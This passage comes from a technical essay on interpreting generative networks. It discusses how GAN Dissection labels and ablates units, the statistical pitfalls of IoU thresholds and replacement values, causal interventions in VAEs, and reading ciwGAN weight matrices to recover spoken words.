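Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same weakness in a study of 18 ways to score labels for units. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether each unit's score fell, as it should. Accuracy fell for only 24% of units, while IoU fell for 94%. When they added random false labels instead, accuracy fell for 70% of units and IoU for 99.8%. Accuracy did badly because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs largely determine the score. The study used image classifiers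 and language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a generator. IoU is a reasonable measure because it passed both tests, but these results don't justify 0.05 as the cut-off.

How much this matters depends on the size of the object. If the unit and the object each cover a share p of the image, chance alone gives an IoU of p / (2 − p). This exceeds 0.05 once p is above 9.5%, and the accuracy stays above 0.75 until p reaches about 14.6%. An unrelated unit can therefore meet both thresholds for a medium-sized object, but for a lamp that covers 2% of the image its IoU would be only 0.01. Chance doesn't explain the table unit's IoU of 0.34 either, because the unit and the tables would each have to cover about half of the average image. Units that barely pass may do so by chance and inflate the counts.

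Choosing the best of several hundred labels for each unit could add to the problem, because it gives many opportunities for an accidental match. Objects also have usual places, so a unit that is active at the top of every image will overlap with ceilings more than chance predicts, even if it does not respond to them. The threshold step offers some protection, because I is 0 in the example above and any more informative threshold would be chosen instead. But the criterion sets no minimum for I / H, so a unit with no informative threshold is still given a threshold. Scoring each unit against the segmentations of other, randomly chosen images would be one way to check for these effects, since it keeps the usual places of objects but breaks any real link between the unit and the image.

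A later version of the method avoids the situation in the example. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set the threshold so that each unit marks 1% of all pixels, and they require an IoU above 0.04. Chance overlap then gives an IoU of at most 0.01, however large the object is. However, even good units get low scores, because a unit that marks 1% of the image can't score more than 0.1 for an object that covers 10% of it. With this rule, Bau and colleagues counted 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours in layer 5 of a kitchen generator.

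Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, compares the units of one layer in an image classifier with random mixtures of the same units. The units matched 72 concepts with an IoU above 0.04, and the mixtures matched 18. Both sets hold the same information, so single units line up with human concepts far better than arbitrary combinations do. Because random mixtures also match some concepts, a count of matching units is more informative when reported with this kind of baseline. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does not deal with generators, but it selects units with statistical tests. In an example with five layers, the tests keep the probability of even one false selection at or below 2.5%.

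### Comparing the labels with people's

The best evidence that most labels are not accidents comes from human raters. Bau and colleagues collected 3,728 labels from online workers for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, with five to nine labels per unit. Each worker saw the images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. Other workers then judged whether the labels were accurate.

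| | Units |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| At least half of the workers chose the same word | 201 |
| Of these, units that the method also labelled (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of these, units with the same word from the method and the workers | 104 |
| Of the 154, units whose automatic label most raters judged accurate | 149 |

When the words differed, the difference was usually small, as with "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". If accidental matches were common among these 154 units, raters would probably have rejected more than five labels.

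This reply covers only units that people could name consistently. Accidental matches are more likely among the other 311, which have no human label to compare with the method's. The raters also judged labels by looking at the most activating images, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of check cannot detect a label that is too broad. In their example, a unit responds to cats and dogs, and "animal" fits its top images as well as "pet" does. Only images that leave the unit inactive, such as one of a bear, show that "pet" is the better label.

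The five rejected labels show the opposite problem, in which the top images mislead people. One unit's 20 most activating images mostly highlighted sofas, so people called it a sofa unit. Across 1,000 images, it was active on ceilings more often than on sofas, and the method labelled it "ceiling". Each description is true for some range of the unit's activity, which a single-word label cannot express.

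For 47 of the 201 units, people agreed on a word but the method found no confident label. Some of these units mark things for which the segmentation network has no class. One responds to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some images, which the generator evidently learned to draw from its training photographs.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that the one they used reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. It does worse on distorted images. In an older bedroom generator, the method found units for "sky", "ground" and "building" because the network had misclassified parts of unrealistic images. To remove these labels, Bau and colleagues computed an FID for each unit from the images that activate it most, and ignored units with an FID of 55 or higher.

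### Labels beyond a fixed list

One solution to the letterbox problem is to describe units in free text. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, asked three people to describe what the 15 most activating images of each unit had in common. Their collection covers about 20,000 units, of which 8,736 come from two BigGAN generators. They used it to train a captioning model, which chooses the description d with the highest value of

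log p(d | images) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the highlighted regions. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any unit.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with human descriptions by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts (higher is better). On held-out units from two BigGAN generators, their model scored 0.49 and 0.52, higher than on any classifier they tested the same way. A model trained only on units from classifiers scored 0.34 on BigGAN. Descriptions for a new kind of generator are therefore likely to be worse unless people first describe some of its units. They present these scores as a basic check of the model, not as proof that the descriptions are useful.

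*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps IoU but replaces the fixed list of classes with any concepts the user writes. A segmentation network that accepts free text marks these concepts in the images. The method then searches for combinations such as "(cat and white) or dog", which suits units that respond to more than one thing. It also divides a unit's activity into five ranges and labels each separately, so it could describe the sofa and ceiling unit properly. On a scene classifier, its IoU scores were close to those based on human annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only classifiers, but the same segmentation network can process generated images.

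Applying GAN Dissection to sound would first require replacing the segmentation network with something that marks when an [s] or a vowel occurs. The unit's map would need stretching only along the time axis. *Network Bending* reports that researchers have already adapted the method to music generation.

### Training a generator to have one concept per filter

Another approach is to train the generator so that its units are easier to label. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a trained generator until each filter in one chosen layer generates a single visual concept, such as the mouth or the hair. Each filter's output is one unit, so the fine-tuning changes what the units mark.

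Their method needs no labels. It groups the layer's filters whose feature maps are active in similar places across many images. One added loss term rewards each filter for being active in the same places as its group's average and in different places from the other groups. Another rewards feature maps that lead to realistic images, because forcing filters into groups tends to damage the images. The researcher chooses the maximum number of groups, and a larger number gives finer concepts. With 24 groups, 512 filters covered 11 concepts, so one concept still takes dozens of filters.

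To test the result, Li and colleagues swapped the feature maps for one facial part between two generated faces. Volunteers then tried to pick which of four images the part came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Generator or method | Mouth | Eyes | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 56.0% | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

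The swaps also stayed local. For mouths in StyleGAN, the average squared change per pixel outside the mouth was 6% of the change inside it, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. But the swaps reduced image quality, raising FID from 12.86 to 18.81 for StyleGAN and from 41.81 to 56.74 for BigGAN.

This is useful for someone who wants a generator with controllable parts, but less useful for understanding an existing generator. Fine-tuning changes the units being studied, so a mouth filter found afterwards may not have existed in the original network.

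### Why a good match is only a correlation

In a classifier, a unit that matches lamps responds to lamps in the image it receives. A generator's unit cannot be detecting anything, because it is active before there is an image. The match does not establish that the unit draws the lamp either.

Suppose two units in the same layer are active in exactly the same places, always where a tree will appear. The next layer gives the first unit large weights and the second unit weights of zero. Both have the same IoU with trees, but only the first influences the image. Conversely, a unit that prevents windows from appearing would be active where there are none, so it would have a low IoU with windows despite its strong effect on them.

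Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches windows, but imperfectly. Bau and colleagues took 800 generated images with large windows and 800 without, and predicted a large window whenever the unit's peak activity exceeded 8.03. This was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units can probably draw them. To find out whether unit 314 itself draws any windows, one has to force it off or on and compare the images.

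## Switching units off and on

Radford and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on their bedroom DCGAN to see whether the generator could produce bedrooms without windows. They drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in a set of 150 generated images. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a position lay on a window from the activations of the second-highest convolutional layer, using positions inside the boxes as positive examples and random positions from the same images as negative ones. The regression gave 200 channels a weight above zero. They generated new random images with these channels intact and with all 200 removed at every position.

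The generator mostly stopped drawing windows. Some disappeared, and others turned into similar-looking objects such as doors and mirrors. The rooms kept their layout, but the images looked worse. The paper reports no comparison with 200 channels picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of this depended on the choice of channels. The paper also shows only example images and does not count the windows before and after.

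### Forcing units to a fixed value

GAN Dissection adds the missing measurements. Bau and colleagues divide a layer's feature map r into two parts. One part holds the values of a chosen set of units U at chosen positions P, and the researcher forces these to a fixed value. The other part, r_rest, holds all the remaining values, which stay as they were. If f stands for the later layers of the generator, there are three images to compare:

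original image = f(r_U, r_rest)

image after ablation = f(0, r_rest)

image after insertion = f(k, r_rest)

The constant k differs by unit and object class. To compute k for doors, Bau and colleagues average each unit's activation over the positions where doors appear, giving more weight to positions that a door covers more fully. The same method would work for a speech generator, with time steps as the positions.

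A segmentation network then measures how much of the object each image contains. The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference between the two forced images:

ACE = mean share of object pixels after insertion − mean share after ablation

Both averages are taken over many random latent vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the shares by the object's average share in unmodified images so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

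Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels. If insertion raises this to 30% and ablation lowers it to 8%, the ACE is 22 percentage points, or 1.1 after dividing by the normal 20%. The formula doesn't include the original image, so the ACE can be positive even when the generator can draw its usual trees without these units. If insertion raised the share to 30% but ablation left it at 20%, for example, the ACE would still be 10 points. The effects of insertion and ablation are therefore worth reporting separately. For their removal experiments, Bau and colleagues give the share of an object's pixels that ablation removes.

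### Searching for a set of units

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they look for the set with the largest ACE. Trying every set is impossible, because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead, they give each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to force it:

value after partial ablation = (1 − α) · r

value after partial insertion = α · k + (1 − α) · r

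A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, and a weight of 1 forces it completely. Because the weights can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once to minimise

−ACE + λ · √(α₁² + α₂² + … + α₅₁₂²)

The second term is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small unless they contribute to the effect. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts with each unit's weight proportional to its IoU with the object, scaled so that the best match has a weight of 1. Afterwards, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero, so that they can compare objects and generators using the same number of units.

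Most positions are uninformative about a rare object such as a door. The search therefore uses positions where the object already appears for half of its sample, and positions where it is absent but would appear if all the units were set to k for the other half. Bau and colleagues measure the final effect without this favourable selection. They ablate units over the whole image and insert them at positions drawn uniformly at random.

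### Which objects disappear

Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the 512 units in layer 4 of a generator of conference rooms, using a different set of 20 for each type of object. Across 1,000 random images, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The type of room also affects how easily an object can be removed. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank, or turned into similar objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much the generator has learned to vary whether an object is present. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the training photographs would contain few exceptions.

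A simpler explanation is that the generator spreads common objects over more units. In the living-room generator, 65 units of layer 4 matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of the sofa units active. A result from DCGAN hints at this too, because removing 200 channels erased most of the windows from its bedrooms, but DCGAN is a different network and the removal also damaged the images.

Ablating larger sets would help distinguish the two explanations. If chairs vanish once 60 or 100 units are off while the room still looks realistic, the limit of 20 was the obstacle. Another test could train several generators on bedroom photographs with different shares of windowless rooms. If Bau and colleagues are right, windows should become easier to remove as windowless rooms become more common, even when the number of window units stays the same.

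Removing an object also shows what the generator puts in its place. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 tree units in a generator of churches, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, and the other objects stayed the same. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed parts of the building that the trees then hid. The remaining units must contain enough information to produce a wall, since nothing else reaches the later layers. But those layers might instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, which would mean the generator computed no hidden wall in the original run.

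### Repairing flawed images

Some units are active mainly in images with visible flaws. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of a sample of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4, and picked 20 units by hand. This took about ten minutes. They then ablated these units and compared the new images with the originals. They used FID to measure each set's distance from 50,000 real photographs, and asked online workers to choose the more realistic image of each pair.

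| | FID | Workers who preferred the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | |
| 20 flaw units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Bau and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 images selected because the flaw units were highly active in them, so these figures do not describe the generator's output as a whole. In an ordinary sample, many images would have little to repair, and the improvement would be smaller.

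Switching off 20 random units neither helps nor harms. This baseline is somewhat weak, though, because the images were selected for high activations on the flaw units, so zeroing those units changes the feature map more than zeroing typical ones. Units that are equally active in the same images would make a fairer comparison.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a record of a talk about the same work, gives different numbers. FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and the preference figures are 79.0% and 50.8%. The relative improvement in FID is about the same, 39% instead of 37%.

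Bau and colleagues also tried to find the flawed units automatically. They computed an FID score for each unit from the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked. Fewer than one match would be expected by chance, so the score is informative, but it missed half of the units people picked. Ablating the 20 worst-scoring units also repaired images.

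### Doors that appear only in some places

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object that was not there. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to k at a single position of layer 4. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, angle, material and style matched that building. Existing windows were especially good places for a new door. If a door was already nearby, it sometimes became larger instead. The same intervention produced almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

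The units therefore do not determine the result by themselves. Bau and colleagues traced the effect of the inserted values by measuring the change in every later layer, relative to each channel's usual size. The change grew with each layer until it peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers can thus override a unit, but how they suppress a door in the sky is still unknown.

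In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment at every position in 10,000 images, this time turning each unit "on" by setting it to the level it exceeds at only 1% of positions. Doors again appeared on buildings and hardly ever in trees or sky, so the pattern does not depend on one particular value of k.

It is less clear that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. At the chosen position, the other 492 units still have the values for sky, and so do the neighbouring positions. Training probably never produced this combination, and the later layers may fail to draw a door because the remaining values outweigh the 20 that were changed. Forcing more units, or a block of neighbouring positions, would show how strongly the surroundings prevent a door from appearing.

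### What the search could have produced by itself

Units chosen to maximise an effect will show one, at least on the images used to choose them. Bau and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the effect on new random images. The tree experiment is stronger evidence because they selected the units by IoU alone, without considering whether switching them off removed trees, and more than half of the tree pixels still disappeared.

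The same study includes a similar test on an image classifier that recognises 365 types of scene. Bau and colleagues ranked the units of one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts in the training images, then tested them on other images. Removing the top 20 of 512 units lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Choosing units on one set of images and testing them on another would work just as well for a generator.

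The same segmentation network guides the search and scores the result, which can mislead even when the test uses new images. Removing the chosen units might leave objects in place but change their appearance so that the network no longer detects them, for instance by making windows look odd. A second segmentation network or human counts would catch this. Bau and colleagues also report no random-unit baseline for object removal, although they report one for image repair.

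Ablation can also miss a real cause. If either of two units is enough to draw a window, switching off only one changes nothing, so both appear useless when tested separately. Unit 314, the kitchen generator's window unit, probably has such substitutes. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role. Switching off several units together helps, but only if they include all the substitutes.

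### Choosing the replacement value

Compensation by other units makes a unit's effect look too small, but the replacement value can make it look too large. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value with a constant. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input, which is what ablation should measure. The second, spoofing, occurs because the later layers also receive the constant. They may treat it as information about some other input, or the constant and the other activations may form a combination that never occurred in training. Spoofing can change the output even if the lost information did not matter.

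To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a with the lowest mean loss when a replaces the component's value

The loss measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original. All constants delete the same information, so any loss beyond that of a* must come from the value inserted. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

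They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. The table compares the effect of the best constant with the effects of other replacements, for the median component:

| Replacement | Effect of the best constant, as a share of this replacement's effect |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| The component's mean | 33.0% |
| Its value on another random input | 17.7% |

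Setting the median component to zero had about nine times the effect of setting it to the best constant. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) has since adopted optimal ablation to find the parts of a language model that perform a task. *MIB* also starts with the mean as the replacement value, then trains that value for at most 1,000 steps.

A tree unit in GAN Dissection is inactive at most positions, so a value close to zero is probably normal for it, and it would be wrong to conclude that 89% of the tree removal is spurious. Setting the unit to its mean would add a faint signal for trees everywhere, even in the sky. Zero would be much more unusual for a unit that is almost always strongly active. A histogram of the unit's activations would show which case applies. In the image-repair experiment, setting 20 random units to zero left FID unchanged, which is also somewhat reassuring. Applying optimal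 ablation to a generator would require choosing a measure of distance between the original and ablated images, and the best constant would depend on that choice.

Setting each unit to a normal value can still produce an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose two units' natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Three common types of intervention on language models also produced activations outside the natural range.

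This does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. The dangerous case is one in which the intervention activates a part of the network that normally does nothing. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four input values and three hidden units, where a total above zero means class A. Its third hidden unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

To turn B into A, they add (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is the average A input minus the average B input.

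| Input | Values | Third hidden unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention succeeds, but the total comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the added difference had revealed how the network recognises A.

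Door insertion could in principle work the same way, since it sets 20 units to their averages at once. The inserted doors fit their buildings, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating it in different contexts. They also suggest checking whether the intervention switches on later units that are normally inactive. In the church generator, one could compare the activations of units in layers 5 to 14 after an insertion with their activations in images where doors appear without intervention.

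Grant and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for interventions that learn which directions to change. They add a loss term that penalises the distance between the changed activations and the average of natural ones that should mean the same thing. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with this term alone reduced the distance between the changed and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still gave the intended answer more than 99% of the time. They caution that smaller distances lower the risk of activating hidden parts of a network but do not remove it.

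### Interventions on variational autoencoders

The same problems appear in variational autoencoders (VAEs), another type of generative model. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an input into a few latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them and serves the same function as a GAN's generator. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of VAE on five image datasets, three times each, for 90 runs in total.

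Their interventions include activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another, but most of their results come from latent traversal. They set one latent variable at a time to values between −3 and 3 and call the mean squared change in the output that variable's causal effect strength. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the effect strength averaged 8.23 for a standard VAE and 5.02 for β-VAE, which has a stronger penalty on the information in its latent variables. β-VAE scored higher on disentanglement, the degree to which each latent variable corresponds to one feature, with 0.31 compared with 0.10 for the standard VAE.

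Roy and colleagues conclude that the two measures trade off against each other. The correlation was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on another dataset of simple shapes, but it was not significant on the other two datasets where they could test it. Each correlation also uses at most five kinds of VAE, so the evidence for a general trade-off is weak.

Interventions can fail on VQ-VAE, one of the six models, because it replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry from a fixed list of 512. On dSprites its effect strength was only 0.17, because most changes to a latent variable left the nearest entry the same and so never reached the decoder. The variables still carried enough information to reconstruct the images well. Roy and colleagues propose swapping whole entries instead.

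In their follow-up study, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) point out that a range of values from −3 to 3 is reasonable for some latent variables and extreme for others. If a variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations away. They therefore scale the range to each variable's spread. If the decoder responds linearly, the fixed range would overstate the example variable's effect tenfold.

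With the new range, they compared five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and dSprites, in 75 runs. On Adult, a table of census data about income, the average effect was 0.0003 for β-VAE and 0.078 for the standard VAE, a 260-fold difference. On dSprites, it was 0.133 for β-VAE and 0.168 for the standard VAE. Different groups of features also shared latent variables more in tables than in images. The score for how well the model separates the groups averaged 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites.

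Across all 75 models, those with higher reconstruction error tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.886). On the Adult dataset, β-VAE's error was about twice that of the standard VAE, so its variables may have had little effect because the model had learned little. Roy and colleagues argue that the penalty weakens the effects in this way, and that models with similar errors still differ in effect strength. They still recommend reporting both effect strength and reconstruction error.

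They also froze one encoder layer at a time at its original values to find out which layer passes on a change in the input. Every layer appeared responsible for nearly 100% of the effect, because freezing any complete layer blocks the whole change in a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before. The same would happen in Progressive GAN, so interventions there have to target particular units or positions within a layer.

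## Reading the weights attached to each latent variable

Traversal and ablation both change something in a running generator and compare the outputs. In January 2025, Šegedin and Beguš aimed to avoid latent interpolation by studying the weights of the fully connected layer directly. Their first experiment needs far fewer labelled outputs than the regression method. They measured the size of the weights attached to each latent variable, then fed those weights to the convolutional layers and examined the resulting sounds.

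### The generator and its nine words

Šegedin and Beguš trained their ciwGAN with 9 word codes and 91 noise variables on 5,803 TIMIT recordings of nine words. Training lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the recordings.

That is about 645 recordings per word. TIMIT has this many because, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus*, all 630 speakers read the same two sentences. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *TIMIT Sentences* lists them as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that."

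The paper isn't entirely clear about which nine words the generator learned, because its word lists differ between parts. The description of a later experiment mentions "beer", which is in neither sentence and is unlikely to have hundreds of recordings. Beguš had earlier used eight TIMIT words (ask, carry, dark, greasy, like, suit, water and year) with 5,165 recordings. Adding the 638 recordings of "rag" gives exactly this paper's total of 5,803. "Oily" also has 638 recordings, but it has two syllables, and the only two-syllable words the paper mentions are "greasy", "carry" and "water". If this reconstruction is right, "beer" might be what the generator's "year" sounds like, but that doesn't explain "wash", which is also mentioned in the later experiment.

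### Measuring the size of the weights

For each latent variable, Šegedin and Beguš averaged the absolute values of its weights:

average size = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|) / 16,384

Without the absolute values, positive and negative weights would cancel. The entries of W₂ in the earlier two-by-two example are 0, 1, 0 and −1. They average 0, but their absolute values average 0.5.

The weights attached to each of the nine word codes were larger in average size than those attached to any of the 91 noise variables. The weights were also concentrated in the time steps where the training words lie. A word that lasts 400 milliseconds covers only six or seven of the 16 steps, and the rest of the recording is silence. Silence sounds the same whatever the word or speaker, so large weights are of little use there. This unsurprising result confirms that the columns of a trained weight matrix line up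 with time in the output.

The large weights of the word codes are also roughly what one would expect, since the Q-network has to recover the code from the sound. A code with weights of ordinary size would typically be outweighed about 5.5 to 1 by the 91 noise variables together, much like z₁₁ at −1 in the study of [s]. Larger weights make the code stand out, but they are not strictly necessary, since the later layers combine 1,024 channels and could detect a faint pattern that is consistent across many of them. Still, the comparison mostly checks whether weight size identifies the variables that matter when researchers already know which ones they are. It is weaker evidence that the same measure would find the important variables in a WaveGAN, which has no word codes.

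The paper gives no significance test for the difference in size, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If word codes were no different from other variables, the chance that nine of them would take the top nine places out of 100 is about 1 in 1.9 trillion, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result in this generator. But the Q-network has to recover the word codes and not the noise variables, and the two kinds of variable take different values during training. Either difference could lead to larger weights for word codes. Training another generator with the same on-or-off variables but no Q-network would help separate their effects.

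### Why a large weight can matter little

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes the standard rule, which measures a weight's importance by its absolute value and removes the least important weights first. It criticises this rule for treating equal changes to any two weights as if they had equal effects.

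One problem is that the size of a weight depends on the scale of its input. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a simple model with weights of 10 and 0.1 for two inputs, which makes the first input look more important. If the second input is a length in metres, converting it to kilometres makes its values 1,000 times smaller, so its weight has to grow from 0.1 to 100 to give the same predictions. The second input then looks more important.

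The two kinds of latent variable in ciwGAN have different scales too. A word code is 1 for one sound in nine and 0 for the others, while a noise variable can take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Their standard deviations are

word code: √(1/9 × 8/9) = 0.31

noise variable: √(1/3) = 0.58

A word code therefore needs weights about 1.8 times as large as those of a noise variable to cause the same variation in the feature map. Some of the difference that Šegedin and Beguš found may only compensate for the smaller spread of the codes. Multiplying each variable's average weight size by its standard deviation would correct for this.

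Wanda, a pruning method for language models, makes a similar correction. It multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input, the square root of the sum of the squared input values over a sample (*Beyond Size*, 2023). Per sound, the norm is 0.33 for a word code and 0.58 for a noise variable, so the conclusion is much the same.

However, the right correction depends on the question. The standard deviation is appropriate for measuring how much a variable contributes to the differences between sounds. In a single sound, the active word code contributes its full weights, while a noise variable contributes half of its weights on average, so raw weight size understates the active code's relative influence.

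The size of a first-layer weight also doesn't reflect what later layers do. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that large input weights do not make an input important if the connections after them are small. For example, a variable with a weight of 2 into a channel that the next layer multiplies by 0.01 contributes 0.02, while a variable with a weight of 0.5 into a channel that the next layer multiplies by 1 contributes 0.5. Multiplying the weights along every path from input to output would solve this in a simple network, but it is unlikely to work well in a deep one, because a ReLU that outputs zero blocks every path through it, and the set of ReLUs that output zero changes from one input to the next.

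How well a weight's size reflects its importance seems to depend on the network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* compares the average absolute weight of each neuron with its contribution to the network's performance. The two were only weakly related in networks with barely enough neurons for their task, but more strongly related in networks with neurons to spare and in those trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The ciwGAN generator probably has plenty to spare, because Ferenc Šegedin later got recognisable speech from generators with 8 channels after the first layer instead of 1,024. Weight size is therefore a more plausible guide here, though the paper compared neurons, not latent variables.

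### Turning a weight matrix into sound

The size of a variable's weights does not show what the variable encodes. To find out, Šegedin and Beguš fed the variable's weight matrix to the first upsampling layer in place of a feature map, which works because the two have the same shape. The remaining layers ran as usual and turned the matrix into a sound.

Each word code's matrix produced its own word. Šegedin and Beguš also tried the nine noise variables with the largest weights, and none produced a word.

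These noise variables serve as a control, because if the convolutional layers turned almost any input into one of the nine words, the noise matrices should have produced words too. The random feature maps in Ferenc Šegedin's follow-up study provide another control. His generators learned six words of synthetic speech. With the standard 1,024 channels, the 200 outputs from random feature maps varied little and contained almost no recognisable speech.

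However, random numbers are quite different from trained weights. A stricter control would shuffle the channels of a word code's own matrix, which would keep the same values at each time step but destroy the pattern across channels. If the word then disappeared, it must have depended on that pattern.

### How close this is to an ordinary latent input

Feeding weights to the convolutional layers only partly avoids the latent space, as the formula for the first layer shows. When the code for word k is 1, the layer adds up the bias b, the word's weight matrix W_k and the scaled noise matrices. Setting all the noise variables to 0 leaves b + W_k. Šegedin and Beguš fed the convolutional layers W_k, which differs from what this latent vector produces only by the missing bias b. Anyone who can choose the latent vector could therefore run almost the same experiment without reading the network's weights.

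Setting the noise to zero leaves b + W_k, which is exactly the average feature map for word k, because each noise variable has a mean of zero and this generator has no ReLU after its first layer. The resulting sound should be something like a typical example of the word, though not the average of all its recordings, because the later layers are not linear.

Beguš came close to the same result from the latent side in 2020. He used fiwGAN, a relative of ciwGAN that represents each word by a pattern of on-or-off features. With three features, for instance, "ask" is (1, 1, 0) and "water" is (0, 1, 0). He set the active features to values far above the 1 used in training. In ciwGAN, the corresponding inputs to the convolutional layers would be:

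| Experiment | Input to the convolutional layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary output for word k | b + W_k + noise |
| Word code at 1, noise at 0 | b + W_k |
| Weight matrix used as input | W_k |
| Word code at 15, random noise | b + 15·W_k + noise |

In the last row, W_k is 15 times as large as usual, while the bias and the noise are unchanged. As the value rises, the input gets closer to a scaled-up copy of the weight matrix. Beguš's results fit this account. With the active features at 2, the six words that fiwGAN had learned best appeared in about half of their outputs. At 15, "dark", "ask", "water" and "carry" each appeared in all 100 outputs, and "greasy" in 93 of 100. The outputs for each word were almost identical, even though the 97 noise variables differed each time.

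fiwGAN also shows what reading the weights can miss. When all three features are 0, no feature matrix enters the sum, so any word assigned to that pattern would have to come from the bias. Someone who examined only the feature matrices could not find it. In fact, Beguš found no word clearly associated with this pattern.

### Why the bias matters

In ciwGAN the division between the bias and the word matrices is partly arbitrary. Exactly one word code is 1 at any time, so one can add the same matrix to all nine word matrices, subtract it from the bias, and get the same sounds as before. Here is a made-up example with two words and a single value in the feature map:

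| | Bias | Weight for word 1 | Weight for word 2 | Layer output for word 1 | Layer output for word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Generator B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The two generators behave identically on every training input. But by weight size, word 1 is three times as important as word 2 in generator A, while the two words are equally important in generator B. Feeding the weights to the later layers would also give different results, because those layers would receive 3 and 1 from generator A but 1 and −1 from generator B.

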